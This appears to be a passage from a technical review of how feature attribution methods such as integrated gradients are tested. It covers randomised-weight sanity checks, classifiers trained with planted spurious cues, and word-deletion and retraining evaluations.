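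*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* mainly recommends stating the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs the question is about. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that about 20,000 model evaluations are enough for this method to answer the kinds of question on which IG and SHAP can fail. It needs that many because the question concerns a whole neighbourhood of continuous inputs. Finding the effect of deleting one word takes only two runs.

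For short texts, deletion tests can take less compute than IG. Deleting each word of a 20-word review in turn takes 21 runs, while IG with 50 steps takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes. But the same review has 190 pairs of words and more than a million possible groups. Attributions are useful for deciding which of these to test, as long as conclusions about what the model relies on come from the tests, not the scores.

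How much an explanation can reveal also depends on what the user already knows about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider a user who knows the model's function class and its prediction for one input. They call an explanation informative if it rules out at least one pattern of predictions on other inputs that this knowledge left possible.

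By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even if its gradients have a known upper limit. Adding a tiny ripple to the function around the input can produce any permitted gradient there without changing the predictions on a finite sample of other inputs. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast gradients can change. SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth.

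Günther and colleagues prove that in these unrestricted classes, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative, so explanations for 500 reference inputs would be as uninformative as an explanation for one.

They also give an example, similar to "Steven" and "Spielberg", in which two features are always equal in the data. Changing the model's output only where the features differ can change the SHAP scores without changing any prediction on real data. Deleting one of two words that always occur together creates an input where the features differ, so the SHAP scores in this example can change because the model's reliance has changed, whereas IG scores can change because of points that no deletion would reach.

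This standard is very strict. An explanation counts as uninformative if any function, however strange, could produce the same explanation and behave differently, even if the explanation makes some behaviour far more likely. Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to future work. Their results are for tabular data, and they leave open whether these hold for text.

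They advise reporting how simple or smooth the model is alongside explanations. That would help with the added term in G, because a limit on how fast the slopes can change also limits c, and therefore how far the scores can move.

### Testing attributions on models with random weights

An older way to check whether attributions depend on the model is to randomise its parameters and see whether the attributions change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) that networks with random weights produced explanations similar to those of trained networks. They expanded this work into *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which made the parameter-randomisation test widely known.

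The test computes attributions for a trained image classifier, replaces the weights of its top layer with random numbers, and computes the attributions again. It repeats this layer by layer down the network until all the weights are random. A second version randomizes only one layer at a time. If the attributions hardly change, they can't be much use for finding faults in what the model learned.

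Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps for a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable on an X-ray from a task where the network estimates a child's age from their bones.

The result for IG depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. When they kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but it stayed high when they used absolute values. The maps looked much the same, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had lost their learned weights. Gradient×input behaved the same way. When they instead trained networks on shuffled labels, the signs of the IG scores changed but the shape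 of the input remained visible.

### Why the map keeps its shape

Integrated gradients (IG) multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. Random weights make the gradient random but don't change this difference. A pixel far from the baseline value tends to get a large positive or negative score, and a pixel equal to the baseline always gets zero. The absolute scores therefore resemble the input image even when the network has learned nothing.

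Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of IG's three inventors, made this point in a note on the first of the two papers. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on black backgrounds. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image are black. The baseline is also black, so IG assigns these pixels a score of zero in every network.

Shared zeros alone can produce a high rank correlation. If two lists of positive scores have a fraction p of zeros in the same places and are otherwise unrelated, their Spearman correlation is about:

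3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This is 0.86 when half the scores are shared zeros and 0.98 when 80% are.

When Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels, the correlation between the absolute scores of the trained and randomised networks dropped only to about 0.4. To find out why, they multiplied each image by two different random vectors and compared the products. The average correlation was 0.424, so the input alone accounted for nearly all the remaining similarity. With the signs kept and all the pixels included, the correlation fell to zero.

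They also found that the sum of the IG scores approached zero as more of the network became random. Completeness explains this, since a random network gives almost the same output for the digit as for a black image. Maps are usually rescaled to the same range for display, which hides this obvious sign that something is wrong.

Sundararajan and Taly's reply shows that IG depends on the weights and that taking absolute values hides much of this dependence, but they don't claim to have shown that IG is trustworthy.

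### Later criticism of the test

Whether an attribution method passes a sanity check can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with multiple objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed, because they highlighted the right object for trained models and gave visibly different maps for random ones. In an ordinary image of a single object, a good map may look like one that merely traces the input.

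*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on how the random weights are chosen. In its experiment on an image network, the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients (IG) fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. A method scores higher the more its maps change, so the constant explainer would fail, but a random number generator would get the best score. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, uncorrelated maps minimise the expected value of SSIM, a common measure of how alike two images look.

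They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its shape when only the top layers are randomized. The lower layers still respond to some parts of the picture and ignore others, and no top layer can make the output depend on something the lower layers ignore. A faithful method therefore has to give the ignored parts low scores both before and after randomization. In ResNet-34, a network with connections that skip over layers, the outputs themselves remained clearly correlated after some layers were randomized.

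The randomisation test also ranked methods differently from interventions. When Binder and colleagues replaced parts of pictures with blurred copies, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation predicted the effects better than plain gradients, gradient×input and IG. The randomisation test put Guided Backpropagation well below those three. Good attributions should still depend on the model, as Binder and colleagues accept, but the size of the change under randomisation is a poor measure of faithfulness.

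### What the input contributes to similarity between checkpoints

Two checkpoints are also two sets of weights applied to the same inputs, so their attributions can be similar for the same reasons. In text studies, keeping the prompt template in the baseline creates shared zeros, because the template's tokens then score zero at every checkpoint. If template tokens make up 60% of all tokens, the formula above gives a rank correlation of 0.92 between absolute scores that are otherwise unrelated. Excluding the template tokens from the comparison solves this problem.

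The remaining tokens' scores can still be somewhat similar across checkpoints because of their embeddings. With random gradients, the typical size of a token's IG score is proportional to the distance between its embedding and the baseline's, so tokens with distant embeddings tend to have large absolute scores at every checkpoint. This effect is probably weaker for words than for pixels, because embedding distance likely varies less between words than brightness does between pixels. But it could still affect Dhayalkar's drift curves, which are based on rankings of absolute gradient×input scores.

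To measure the similarity that comes from the input, one can copy the model, keep its embeddings, replace all its other weights with random ones, and compute attributions on the reference inputs with the usual settings. The average similarity between these attributions and those of a trained checkpoint, taken over several random copies, gives a floor. Suppose the floor is 0.42 and two late checkpoints have a similarity of 0.60. They are only 0.18 above the floor, out of a possible 0.58, so calling their attributions 60% stable would be misleading.

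The encoder in the checkpoint from before fine-tuning already contains what the model learned in pretraining, so that checkpoint can't replace the random copy. For the same reason, Zafar and colleagues' comparison with partly reset text classifiers can't separate similarity due to the word embeddings from similarity due to the encoder.

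## Testing attributions on models with a planted cue

Randomising a network's weights can show that attributions depend on the model, but not that they match what the model relies on. For an ordinary film-review classifier, nobody knows beforehand which words the model relies on. Researchers therefore plant a cue by adding an artificial feature to the training data and tying it to the label, so that the model learns to use a feature whose position they know.

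The full procedure goes as follows:

1. Choose a cue, such as a nonsense word, and insert it into some training examples so that it goes with one label.
2. Train one model on the altered data and a control model on the original data.
3. Insert, swap or remove the cue in new examples to confirm that the first model uses it and the control model doesn't.
4. Compute attributions on inputs that contain the cue, and check whether the cue gets the highest score.
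5. Obtain several models or checkpoints that rely on the cue to different degrees, and check whether its score rises and falls with the measured reliance.

Finding the cue and tracking how strongly a model relies on it are separate tests, and a method can pass one and fail the other. Suppose swapping the cue changes 80%, 40% and 10% of the predictions of three models. A method that always gives the cue 30% of the attribution, more than any other word, finds it every time but can't show that the third model barely uses it. A method that gives the cue 16%, 8% and 2% tracks reliance in exact proportion, although other words may rank higher. Comparing checkpoints requires a method that tracks reliance, but the most detailed results for text are about finding the cue.

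### Nonsense words as cues

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in three datasets: short film review sentences (SST-2), full IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. They trained BERT and an LSTM, both of which are small and old by today's standards. They used three types of cue, made from tokens that didn't occur in the original data:

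- Single token: #0 in a text means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 set the label only if a further special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: #0 and #1 are both present, and whichever comes first sets the label.

In a blog post of the same title, Filippova and Ebert (2022), two of the paper's authors, illustrate the ordered pair with the nonsense words "zeroa" and "onea". The sentence "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is labeled 0 (negative) because "zeroa" comes first. With "zeroa" alone, the sentence keeps its original positive label. The training data included sentences with only one of the tokens so that the model couldn't rely on just one of them.

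To check that the models used the cues, Bastings and colleagues built test sets in which every example contained a cue and the cue alone set the label. All the BERT models scored at least 99.7% and all the LSTMs at least 99.8%, while control models scored 50%. This test is an intervention because the researchers inserted the cues regardless of what the text said. The models followed the cue even though it often contradicted the review. On unaltered texts, they lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, so an ordinary test set would hardly have revealed their reliance on the cues.

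The main measure was precision. For a cue of k tokens, this is the share of them that appear among the k highest-scoring tokens in the text. Averaging the published figures over all nine combinations of dataset and cue gives:

| Attribution method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| IG, mask baseline (unknown-word token for the LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
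| Gradient×input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gradient, average of its entries | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| IG, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The L2 norm is taken over a token's gradient entries. LIME runs the model on copies of the text (3,000 here) with random words hidden, then fits a linear model to the outputs. Random scores had a precision of at most 0.10.

The simplest method was the best one for BERT, with precision below 0.96 in only one combination. On the LSTM, it ranked near the bottom, and IG with a zero baseline ranked first. Results on one architecture are therefore a poor guide to results on another. Results on one type of cue are also a poor guide to results on another, since gradient×input found every single-token cue in the LSTM but had a precision of only 0.35 for the token in context on IMDB.

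IG's results on BERT depended heavily on the settings. The mask baseline was clearly the best of the three, although Aghababaei and colleagues found it slightly worse than the others in deletion tests on RoBERTa. With the mask baseline and 100 steps, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the average precision from 0.65 to 0.43. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. With the zero baseline, IG had exactly the same precision as gradient×input in all nine combinations, so averaging along the path did not improve precision. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' later findings for larger language models.

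A method can have seemingly tolerable precision and still do badly on a cue of two tokens. For the token in context on IMDB, IG with the mask baseline had a precision of 0.62, but a reader would have had to check 110 tokens on average to find both parts of the cue, compared with two for the L2 norm. IG often ranked one token at the top and the other far down, in which case an auditor would see only half of the rule the model had learned.

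Bastings and colleagues compared ways of combining the gradient entries only for plain gradients; for IG they always summed the signed products. The L2 norm and the average give very different results on BERT, probably because BERT subtracts the mean of each token's vector from its entries before the first layer. Adding the same amount to every entry of a word embedding therefore doesn't change the output, so the gradient entries sum to zero and their average contains only rounding error. This error tends to be largest where the gradient is largest, but its sign is more or less random, so the cue would rank at the top about half the time and near the bottom otherwise. The reported precision of 0.34 to 0.46 fits this well. IG's signed sum avoids the problem because it multiplies each entry by the embedding difference before adding.

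All these figures come from one training run and one checkpoint per model, so they don't show how much precision varies with the seed.

The gradient norm succeeds at finding cues, but it is not a good measure of reliance. It has no sign, so it can't show which label a word supports, and its size depends on how confident the model is. The gradient of a two-class probability p equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is the same for every word in a text, so it can't change how the words rank, and the choice between logit and probability made no real difference for plain gradients. But the factor can change a lot between checkpoints. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the factor falls from 0.09 to 0.001, and the cue's score falls by about 99% even if the logit depends on the cue just as much as before.

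### Actors' names at different frequencies

A nonsense word that always appears with one label is about as easy a cue as a model could learn. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a cue closer to the Spielberg example. They replaced actors' names in a few of their extracts from IMDB reviews, so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and then trained GPT-2 to classify the extracts.

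They tested reliance by swapping names in about 10,000 test reviews. The models below had seen the planted names in 0.3% of the training data, or 72 reviews:

| Review | Accuracy with the original name | Accuracy with the name tied to the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% |

The average drop was 33 percentage points. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training data, the models misclassified every review with a contradicting name. Swapping names still caused a 4-point drop when the names appeared in only 0.1% of the data and only 80% of a name's appearances were in reviews with the matching label.

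Eshuijs and colleagues put either the planted name or a random name in the same place in a review, and measured how well the attribution scores separated the two. This test is stricter than checking whether the cue ranks first, because a method that highlights every name would fail it. IG separated planted from random names less well than LIME at every frequency they tried. It also did less well than their own method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which traces the contributions of single attention heads back to the tokens they attend to.

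The test somewhat favored HTA, which the researchers designed after working out how these same models process the planted names. They acknowledge that HTA may not work for other kinds of shortcut. However, switching off the heads that HTA picks out provides some independent support for the method. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 30 points to 6, so those heads account for most of the effect.

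Eshuijs and colleagues varied the frequency to get models with weak, medium and strong reliance. Testing whether a name's score grows with the loss of accuracy requires such a range, but they used the models only to compare how well each method separates the names.

### A trigger token followed through training

Dhayalkar planted a cue in text and followed its attribution from epoch to epoch. Each training example had a 0.8 probability of getting a trigger token at the start, either [SPUR_POS] or [SPUR_NEG] depending on its label. The validation examples had no triggers. The models, tasks and attribution method (gradient×input) were the same as in the experiment on the Reasoning Stabilization Point (RSP), the epoch at which drift counts as settled.

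After each epoch, Dhayalkar calculated the trigger's average share of total absolute attribution across 200 training examples with triggers. The share peaked near the RSP while validation accuracy stayed high. Dhayalkar concludes that attributions can expose a growing reliance on a shortcut that accuracy doesn't show.

The accuracy figures weren't quite so uninformative. This is the peak accuracy on examples without triggers:

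| Model and task | Trained without triggers (%) | Trained with triggers (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 91.21 | 89.87 | −1.34 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.91 | 84.56 | −4.35 |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 92.09 | 90.63 | −1.46 |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.39 | 88.82 | −2.57 |

Accuracy fell in all four settings, and for DistilBERT on QNLI the drop was about 20 times the standard deviation between seeds. The paper's point still holds for a single run, because a developer who had only the model trained with triggers would have nothing to compare 84.56% with and might well be satisfied with it. The drop mostly suggests that the models learned less from the text when the trigger already revealed the answer. It doesn't measure reliance on the trigger, because these examples contain no triggers.

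The RSP was epoch 3 in all these runs too, so "near the RSP" means only that the peak came somewhere around the middle of training.

What happened to reliance after the peak is unclear, because the paper reports no test in which someone swaps or removes the trigger. The falling share could mean that the models relied less on the trigger later on, but saturation could produce the same curve. Take the earlier saturation example, in which a feature adds 1 − exp(−k) to the output. Let the feature be the trigger, let k grow with each epoch, and let the other words' absolute scores always add up to 0.1:

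| Epoch | k | Effect of removing the trigger | Trigger's gradient×input | Trigger's share of the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 79% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 25% |

The share peaks at epoch 3 and then collapses, while the model relies more on the trigger with each epoch. These numbers are invented, but the reported results don't rule out this explanation.

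The missing test would be easy to run. At every checkpoint, one could run the model on four versions of new examples: with the trigger that matches the label, with the opposite trigger, with a neutral token that training never tied to a label, and with no token. The neutral token matters because removing the trigger also shortens the text and shifts all the other words. The change in the logit difference between versions measures the model's reliance on the trigger, and one could plot it next to the attribution share. If both peak at the same epoch, the share was a good guide to reliance. If the effect of swapping triggers keeps growing after epoch 3, the falling share is misleading.

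With 200 examples and five checkpoints, the test takes 4,000 forward passes per run, which is far less computation than training. Held-out examples would also be better than training examples, since a model may have memorised some of the examples it was trained on. Repeating the attributions with integrated gradients would show whether saturation was the cause.

### When reliance on the cue shrinks

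Experiments on images have compared the size of attributions with measured reliance. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, study classifiers that recognise types of ship. In one experiment, the correct answer depended on the superstructure, the part of a ship above the deck. The researchers tinted the hull red or blue, and in 90% of the training images the colour matched the label. They then trained networks with five methods that reduce reliance on the colour by different amounts:

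- ERM is ordinary training, with no attempt to remove the cue.
- SUBG drops training images until every combination of label and colour is equally common.
- JTT trains a first model, then trains a second one that gives more weight to the first one's mistakes.
- GroupDRO concentrates on whichever combination of label and colour currently has the highest loss.
- DFR keeps the ordinary network but retrains its last layer on balanced data.

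To measure reliance, they recoloured the hull and calculated the flip rate, which is how many correct predictions changed. They compared this with worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the combination of label and colour it handles worst. For the attribution methods, they calculated the share of the attribution that fell on the hull, which takes up about 12% of the picture. One method, RISE, hides random parts of the picture and records how the output changes.

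| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Flip rate | IG share on hull | Grad-CAM share | RISE share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| JTT | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| SUBG | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GroupDRO | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| DFR | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

Across 35 configurations with different cues, training methods and seeds, the flip rate correlated with worst-group accuracy at −0.97. The flip rate for the hull colour varied by 0.27 between training methods, while the IG and Grad-CAM shares varied by at most 0.05. Mohammad and Younis conclude that attribution locates the cue but doesn't measure how much the decision depends on it.

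The two measures are closely related by arithmetic, so a correlation as strong as −0.97 is unsurprising. Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 pictures right when the colour fits the label, and 40 of the same 100 when it doesn't. If those 40 are among the 95, recolouring changes 55 of the 135 correct answers, a flip rate of 41%. Any classifier that does badly on the wrong colour will therefore have a high flip rate. The correlation mainly confirms that the recolouring works as intended, and Mohammad and Younis present it only as supporting evidence for their measure.

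Comparing the ranges of the two measures isn't entirely fair, because a share of the attribution and a rate of changed predictions are different quantities and need not change by equal amounts. From ERM to DFR, for example, the flip rate fell by 69% and the IG share by about 5%. But IG's shares are also in the wrong order, so no rescaling would make them a usable measure of reliance. DFR has barely a third of SUBG's flip rate but a higher IG share. JTT and SUBG have nearly the same flip rate, but their IG shares are the furthest apart of any pair.

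Part of the problem may be that a share of this kind presumably ignores the signs of the scores. DFR changes only the last layer, so the layers below still respond to the hull's colour, and the new last layer may make those responses cancel out. If the hull's pixels contribute +0.3 and −0.1 before retraining and +0.2 and −0.2 afterwards, their absolute total stays at 0.4 while their signed sum falls from 0.2 to 0. The signed sum of the IG scores over the whole hull could therefore work better, and would be easy to test. The same applies to text, where Dhayalkar also used shares of absolute scores.

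RISE did worst, even though it works by changing the image. The share of its attribution that fell on the hull equalled the hull's share of the image area, as it would if the attribution were spread evenly. The classifiers had learned to use colour, and hiding random patches is evidently a different intervention from changing a colour, so an attribution method based on interventions has to use one that affects the cue.

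### A graded cue with the opposite result

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, report attributions that do follow reliance. Their method, also called Hide and Seek, finds the part of an image that shows a concept such as "smiling", hides it, and records how much the predicted probability changes. To test it, they added a coloured block at a fixed position in the training images, with one colour for each class. They trained 11 classifiers, each with a different share of training images containing a block, from none to all.

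They measured reliance on the block by the accuracy gap, which is the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy on images with blocks. It starts near zero and becomes more negative as the classifiers rely more on the block. The attributions, however, were for real concepts, 26 for photographs of faces (CelebA) and 103 for everyday scenes (COCO-Stuff). If a classifier uses the block instead of these concepts, their average absolute score should fall along with the accuracy gap, which would give a positive correlation:

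| Method | Faces | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM with ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM with CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

TCAV measures how the output changes along an internal direction that represents a concept. PCBM trains a simple model to imitate the classifier using only concepts, and uses that model's weights as attributions. The three versions of PCBM use different networks to recognise concepts. Only Hide and Seek had a strong positive correlation on both datasets. The experiment didn't include IG.

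The paper is inconsistent about what it correlated. The table's caption refers to the accuracy gap at 11 rates, but the text refers to clean accuracy at four. The reported significance levels fit 11 points and would be impossible with four, so the caption is probably right about the number of rates.

The *HullProbe* and *Hide and Seek* results seem to conflict, but the experiments differ in almost every respect:

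| | *HullProbe* | *Hide and Seek* |
|---|---|---|
| What changes reliance | Training method | Share of training images with the cue |
| What the attribution scores | The planted cue | Real concepts other than the cue |
| How the scores enter the test | As a share of the total | As an average absolute size |
| Attribution methods | IG, Grad-CAM, RISE | Hide and Seek, TCAV, PCBM |
| Criterion | How far the scores move | Correlation with the accuracy gap |

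The most important difference is probably in what they score. Tokas and colleagues inferred reliance on the block from a decline in everything else. They did not check whether an attribution finds the block or how high the block scores. Their approach can work even if nobody knows what the cue is, but a general decline has other possible causes. For example, a classifier that had learned less would also react less to hidden concepts.

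A correlation is also a more lenient criterion than a range. The cue becomes more common from each classifier to the next, so any score that falls fairly steadily across them will correlate strongly with the accuracy gap, even if it falls by only 1% in total. Mohammad and Younis acknowledge that changes in Grad-CAM's share can correlate with worst-group accuracy and still be far too small to show how much reliance has changed.

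Hide and Seek is a kind of deletion test. In both experiments, the measure that tracked reliance involved changing the relevant part of the picture and running the model again. Neither result supports using the size of IG scores to measure reliance. Both experiments also compare separately trained models, not checkpoints from one run, so they do not show how well attributions follow a cue that a model picks up or drops during training.

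### Cues that nobody suspects

In all the experiments so far, the researchers knew which cue they had planted, but a developer inspecting an ordinary classifier doesn't know which spurious cue, if any, it relies on. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests how much this matters. The experiments used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, with one of three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

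They confirmed reliance by adding the cue to pictures that the classifier hadn't assigned to the cue's class. A model counted as relying on the cue if this moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. They then compared attribution maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which unrelated images score close to 0. For IG and the hospital tag, the results were:

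| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag, picture with the tag; ideal map marking only the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model, picture with the tag; the same ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Both models, picture without the tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

When the picture contains the tag, IG marks it fairly well, even for models that ignore it. On the dog photographs, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.79 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.77 for the one that didn't. A developer who saw a highlighted tag would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the model relied on it, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that a sound model did. One would expect a method that multiplies the gradient by the input to mark a visible, high-contrast object.

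The last row covers a developer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues treat high similarity here as a bad sign, since it means the faulty model's maps look normal. By their own rule of thumb, IG's values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean only weak similarity, so the maps did differ. That difference doesn't help the developer much, because two normal models with different seeds might differ just as much, and a map of a picture without the tag can't highlight the tag. For the blurred background, none of the attribution methods reliably indicated the problem, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

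They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). IG wasn't part of this study, but SmoothGrad was. These are the median answers for the classifier that relied on a cue:

| Explanation shown | Not told of possible cues | Told of possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
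| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but the median answer was a clear rejection only among those who had been warned what to look for and had TCAV, which gives a score for each named concept. With SmoothGrad, the warning made no difference to the median. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues and argues that some may be effective.

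Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attributions to confirm a suspicion that a model relies on a particular cue, by computing them on inputs that contain the cue and for the class it goes with. Since IG marked the tag even for models that ignored it, it also seems wise to add the cue to other inputs and see whether the model's predictions change.

For text, a reader can notice a cue in a list of words, but only if the reference inputs contain it. Dhayalkar's drift curves came from 500 validation examples without triggers, so they could not have shown a trigger's score. Only the separate set of 200 examples could, and choosing that set required knowing about the trigger. Rare cues in real data can be missed in the same way. A name that occurs in 0.3% of reviews, the frequency at which Eshuijs and colleagues measured a 33-point loss of accuracy, has a 22% chance of being absent from 500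 randomly chosen reference reviews. Choosing reference inputs to cover rare names, ratings and formatting, rather than drawing them at random, makes such a cue easier to find.

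## Testing attributions on ordinary words by changing the words

When nobody has planted a cue, researchers can still find out what a model relies on by editing ordinary texts and running the model again. Five kinds of edit are common. In this table, x is the original text and F is the output that stands for the predicted concept, such as the logit difference for positive sentiment:

| Edit | Score | Question it answers |
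|---|---|---|
| Remove one word | F(x) − F(x without the word) | How much does the output depend on this word when all the others are present? |
| Remove the k highest-scoring words | F(x) − F(x without those words) | How much does it depend on these words together? |
| Keep only those k words | F(x) − F(those words alone) | Are these words enough to produce the output? |
| Remove them from all the data and retrain | Accuracy of the new model | Can a model still learn the label without them? |
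| Change one concept | F(edited text) − F(x) | How much does the output depend on the concept? |

IG scores explain F, so F is also the right quantity to measure after an edit. Many studies measure accuracy instead, but accuracy changes only when an edit changes the predicted class.

### Removing one word or several

Removing one word at a time is the most direct check, because it gives a measured effect to compare with each IG score. But removing either of two redundant words, like "brilliant" and "superb" in the earlier example, can have no effect even though the prediction depends on at least one of them being present.

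Removing the highest-scoring words together partly solves this. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, mask a share of the top tokens, such as 10%, recompute the attributions on the masked text, mask another 10%, and continue until no token is left. They recompute because a word may start to matter only once another is gone. They call an attribution faithful only if performance falls below its level with random tokens masked, and they score it by the area between the two curves:

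score = average over all masking levels of (performance with random tokens masked − performance with top tokens masked)

Random tokens are a weak baseline because many of them are words like "the" and "of". A method that always highlighted adjectives would probably pass this test on a film-review classifier, whatever the classifier relied on. Random edits can also have a sizeable effect. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) scores the words of a prompt by their influence on a language model's response. Editing the prompt according to these scores shifted the sentiment of the response by 0.252, and random edits shifted it about half as much, by 0.131.

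The removal test also uses only the order of the scores. If every IG score were ten times too large, the test would remove the same words first and give the same result. So even if a method passes easily, we can't conclude that a word whose score rose from 0.5 to 2.2 now matters four times as much.

It's fairer to compare signed attribution methods only with other signed methods. Removing words in order of their signed scores takes out the words that support the predicted class first and leaves the opposing words in place. This can push the model towards the wrong answer, so that it performs worse than it would on a completely masked text. Removing words by absolute score can't do this, because it mixes supporting and opposing words.

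### Keeping only the top words

Keeping only the top words tests whether they are sufficient. For language models that write whole responses, Amara and colleagues measure this with a similarity score:

SimFid(τ) = average over prompts of cos(E(f(top τ% of the words)), E(f(x)))

Here f(x) is the model's response to the full prompt, and E turns a response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A value of 1 means that the responses to the shortened and original prompts have the same representation. They computed this on 1,000 instructions of fewer than 60 tokens, replacing each missing word with an ellipsis. They cite earlier work that found no significant difference between deleting words, replacing them with default tokens and swapping them for random words. But the choice made a large difference in Basu and Chakraborty's example, so we can't assume that it doesn't matter.

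A high score means little unless one knows how well the model does with no words at all. Mudrakarta and colleagues counted which words most often received the highest IG score in their system for answering questions about images, then deleted all other words from the questions. With only the word "color" left, the system kept more than 50% of its original accuracy of 61.1%, but it kept 44.3% of it even with empty questions, because it could often guess the answer from the image. The word may therefore have added as little as 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

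The number of words kept can also decide the result. Some tests keep each word with a probability that depends on its score, so a method with higher average scores keeps more words, which Huang and Chan point out can inflate its result. If one method keeps 12 words of a 20-word review on average and another keeps 4, the first will usually preserve more of the output, even if it picks its words badly. Huang and Chan correct for this by comparing methods at the same expected probability of keeping a word. The same problem can arise between checkpoints, because a general rise in IG scores during training would make the attributions look more faithful.

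### Retraining without the words

A model that gives a strange output for a text with gaps may be reacting to the gaps themselves. To avoid this problem, Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-scoring features from all the data, trains a new model on what is left and measures the new model's accuracy. Because the new model was trained on data with gaps, a drop in accuracy means that the removed features carried information that the remaining ones didn't.

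Removing a word from all the reviews and training a new model tests whether the label can be learned without that word, not whether the original checkpoint relies on it. Suppose a checkpoint relies entirely on "Steven" in reviews where "Steven" and "Spielberg" always occur together. A faithful attribution marks "Steven", and deleting that word changes the checkpoint's output. But a new model trained without "Steven" can learn the label just as well from "Spielberg", so accuracy doesn't fall and the attribution looks wrong.

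Recomputing the attributions and retraining after each round of removals reduces this problem, but Madsen, Reddy and Chandar list several others. Retraining takes a lot of computation and still measures a different model from the one people will use. It also leaks the correct label, because the explanation determines where the gaps go, and a new model can learn to infer the label from their positions. Retraining is a particularly poor choice for comparing ten checkpoints, since it replaces all of them with new models.

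### Texts unlike anything in the training data

Without retraining, removing words can still give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. According to Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, pretraining a masked language model usually involves masking only 12% or 15% of tokens, while a removal test masks anywhere from 0% to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning uses no masks, so the model may also lose what it learned about the mask token.

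They found clear evidence of the problem in RoBERTa. When every token is masked, the only information left is the length of the text. A model should still do at least as well as always guessing the most common class, but models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

They solve this by including masks in fine-tuning. They leave half of each training batch unchanged. For every text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens at random. Across 16 datasets, this didn't lower performance on unmasked texts, although training took about twice as many epochs. On two sets of artificial stories, some runs of the larger RoBERTa failed to converge.

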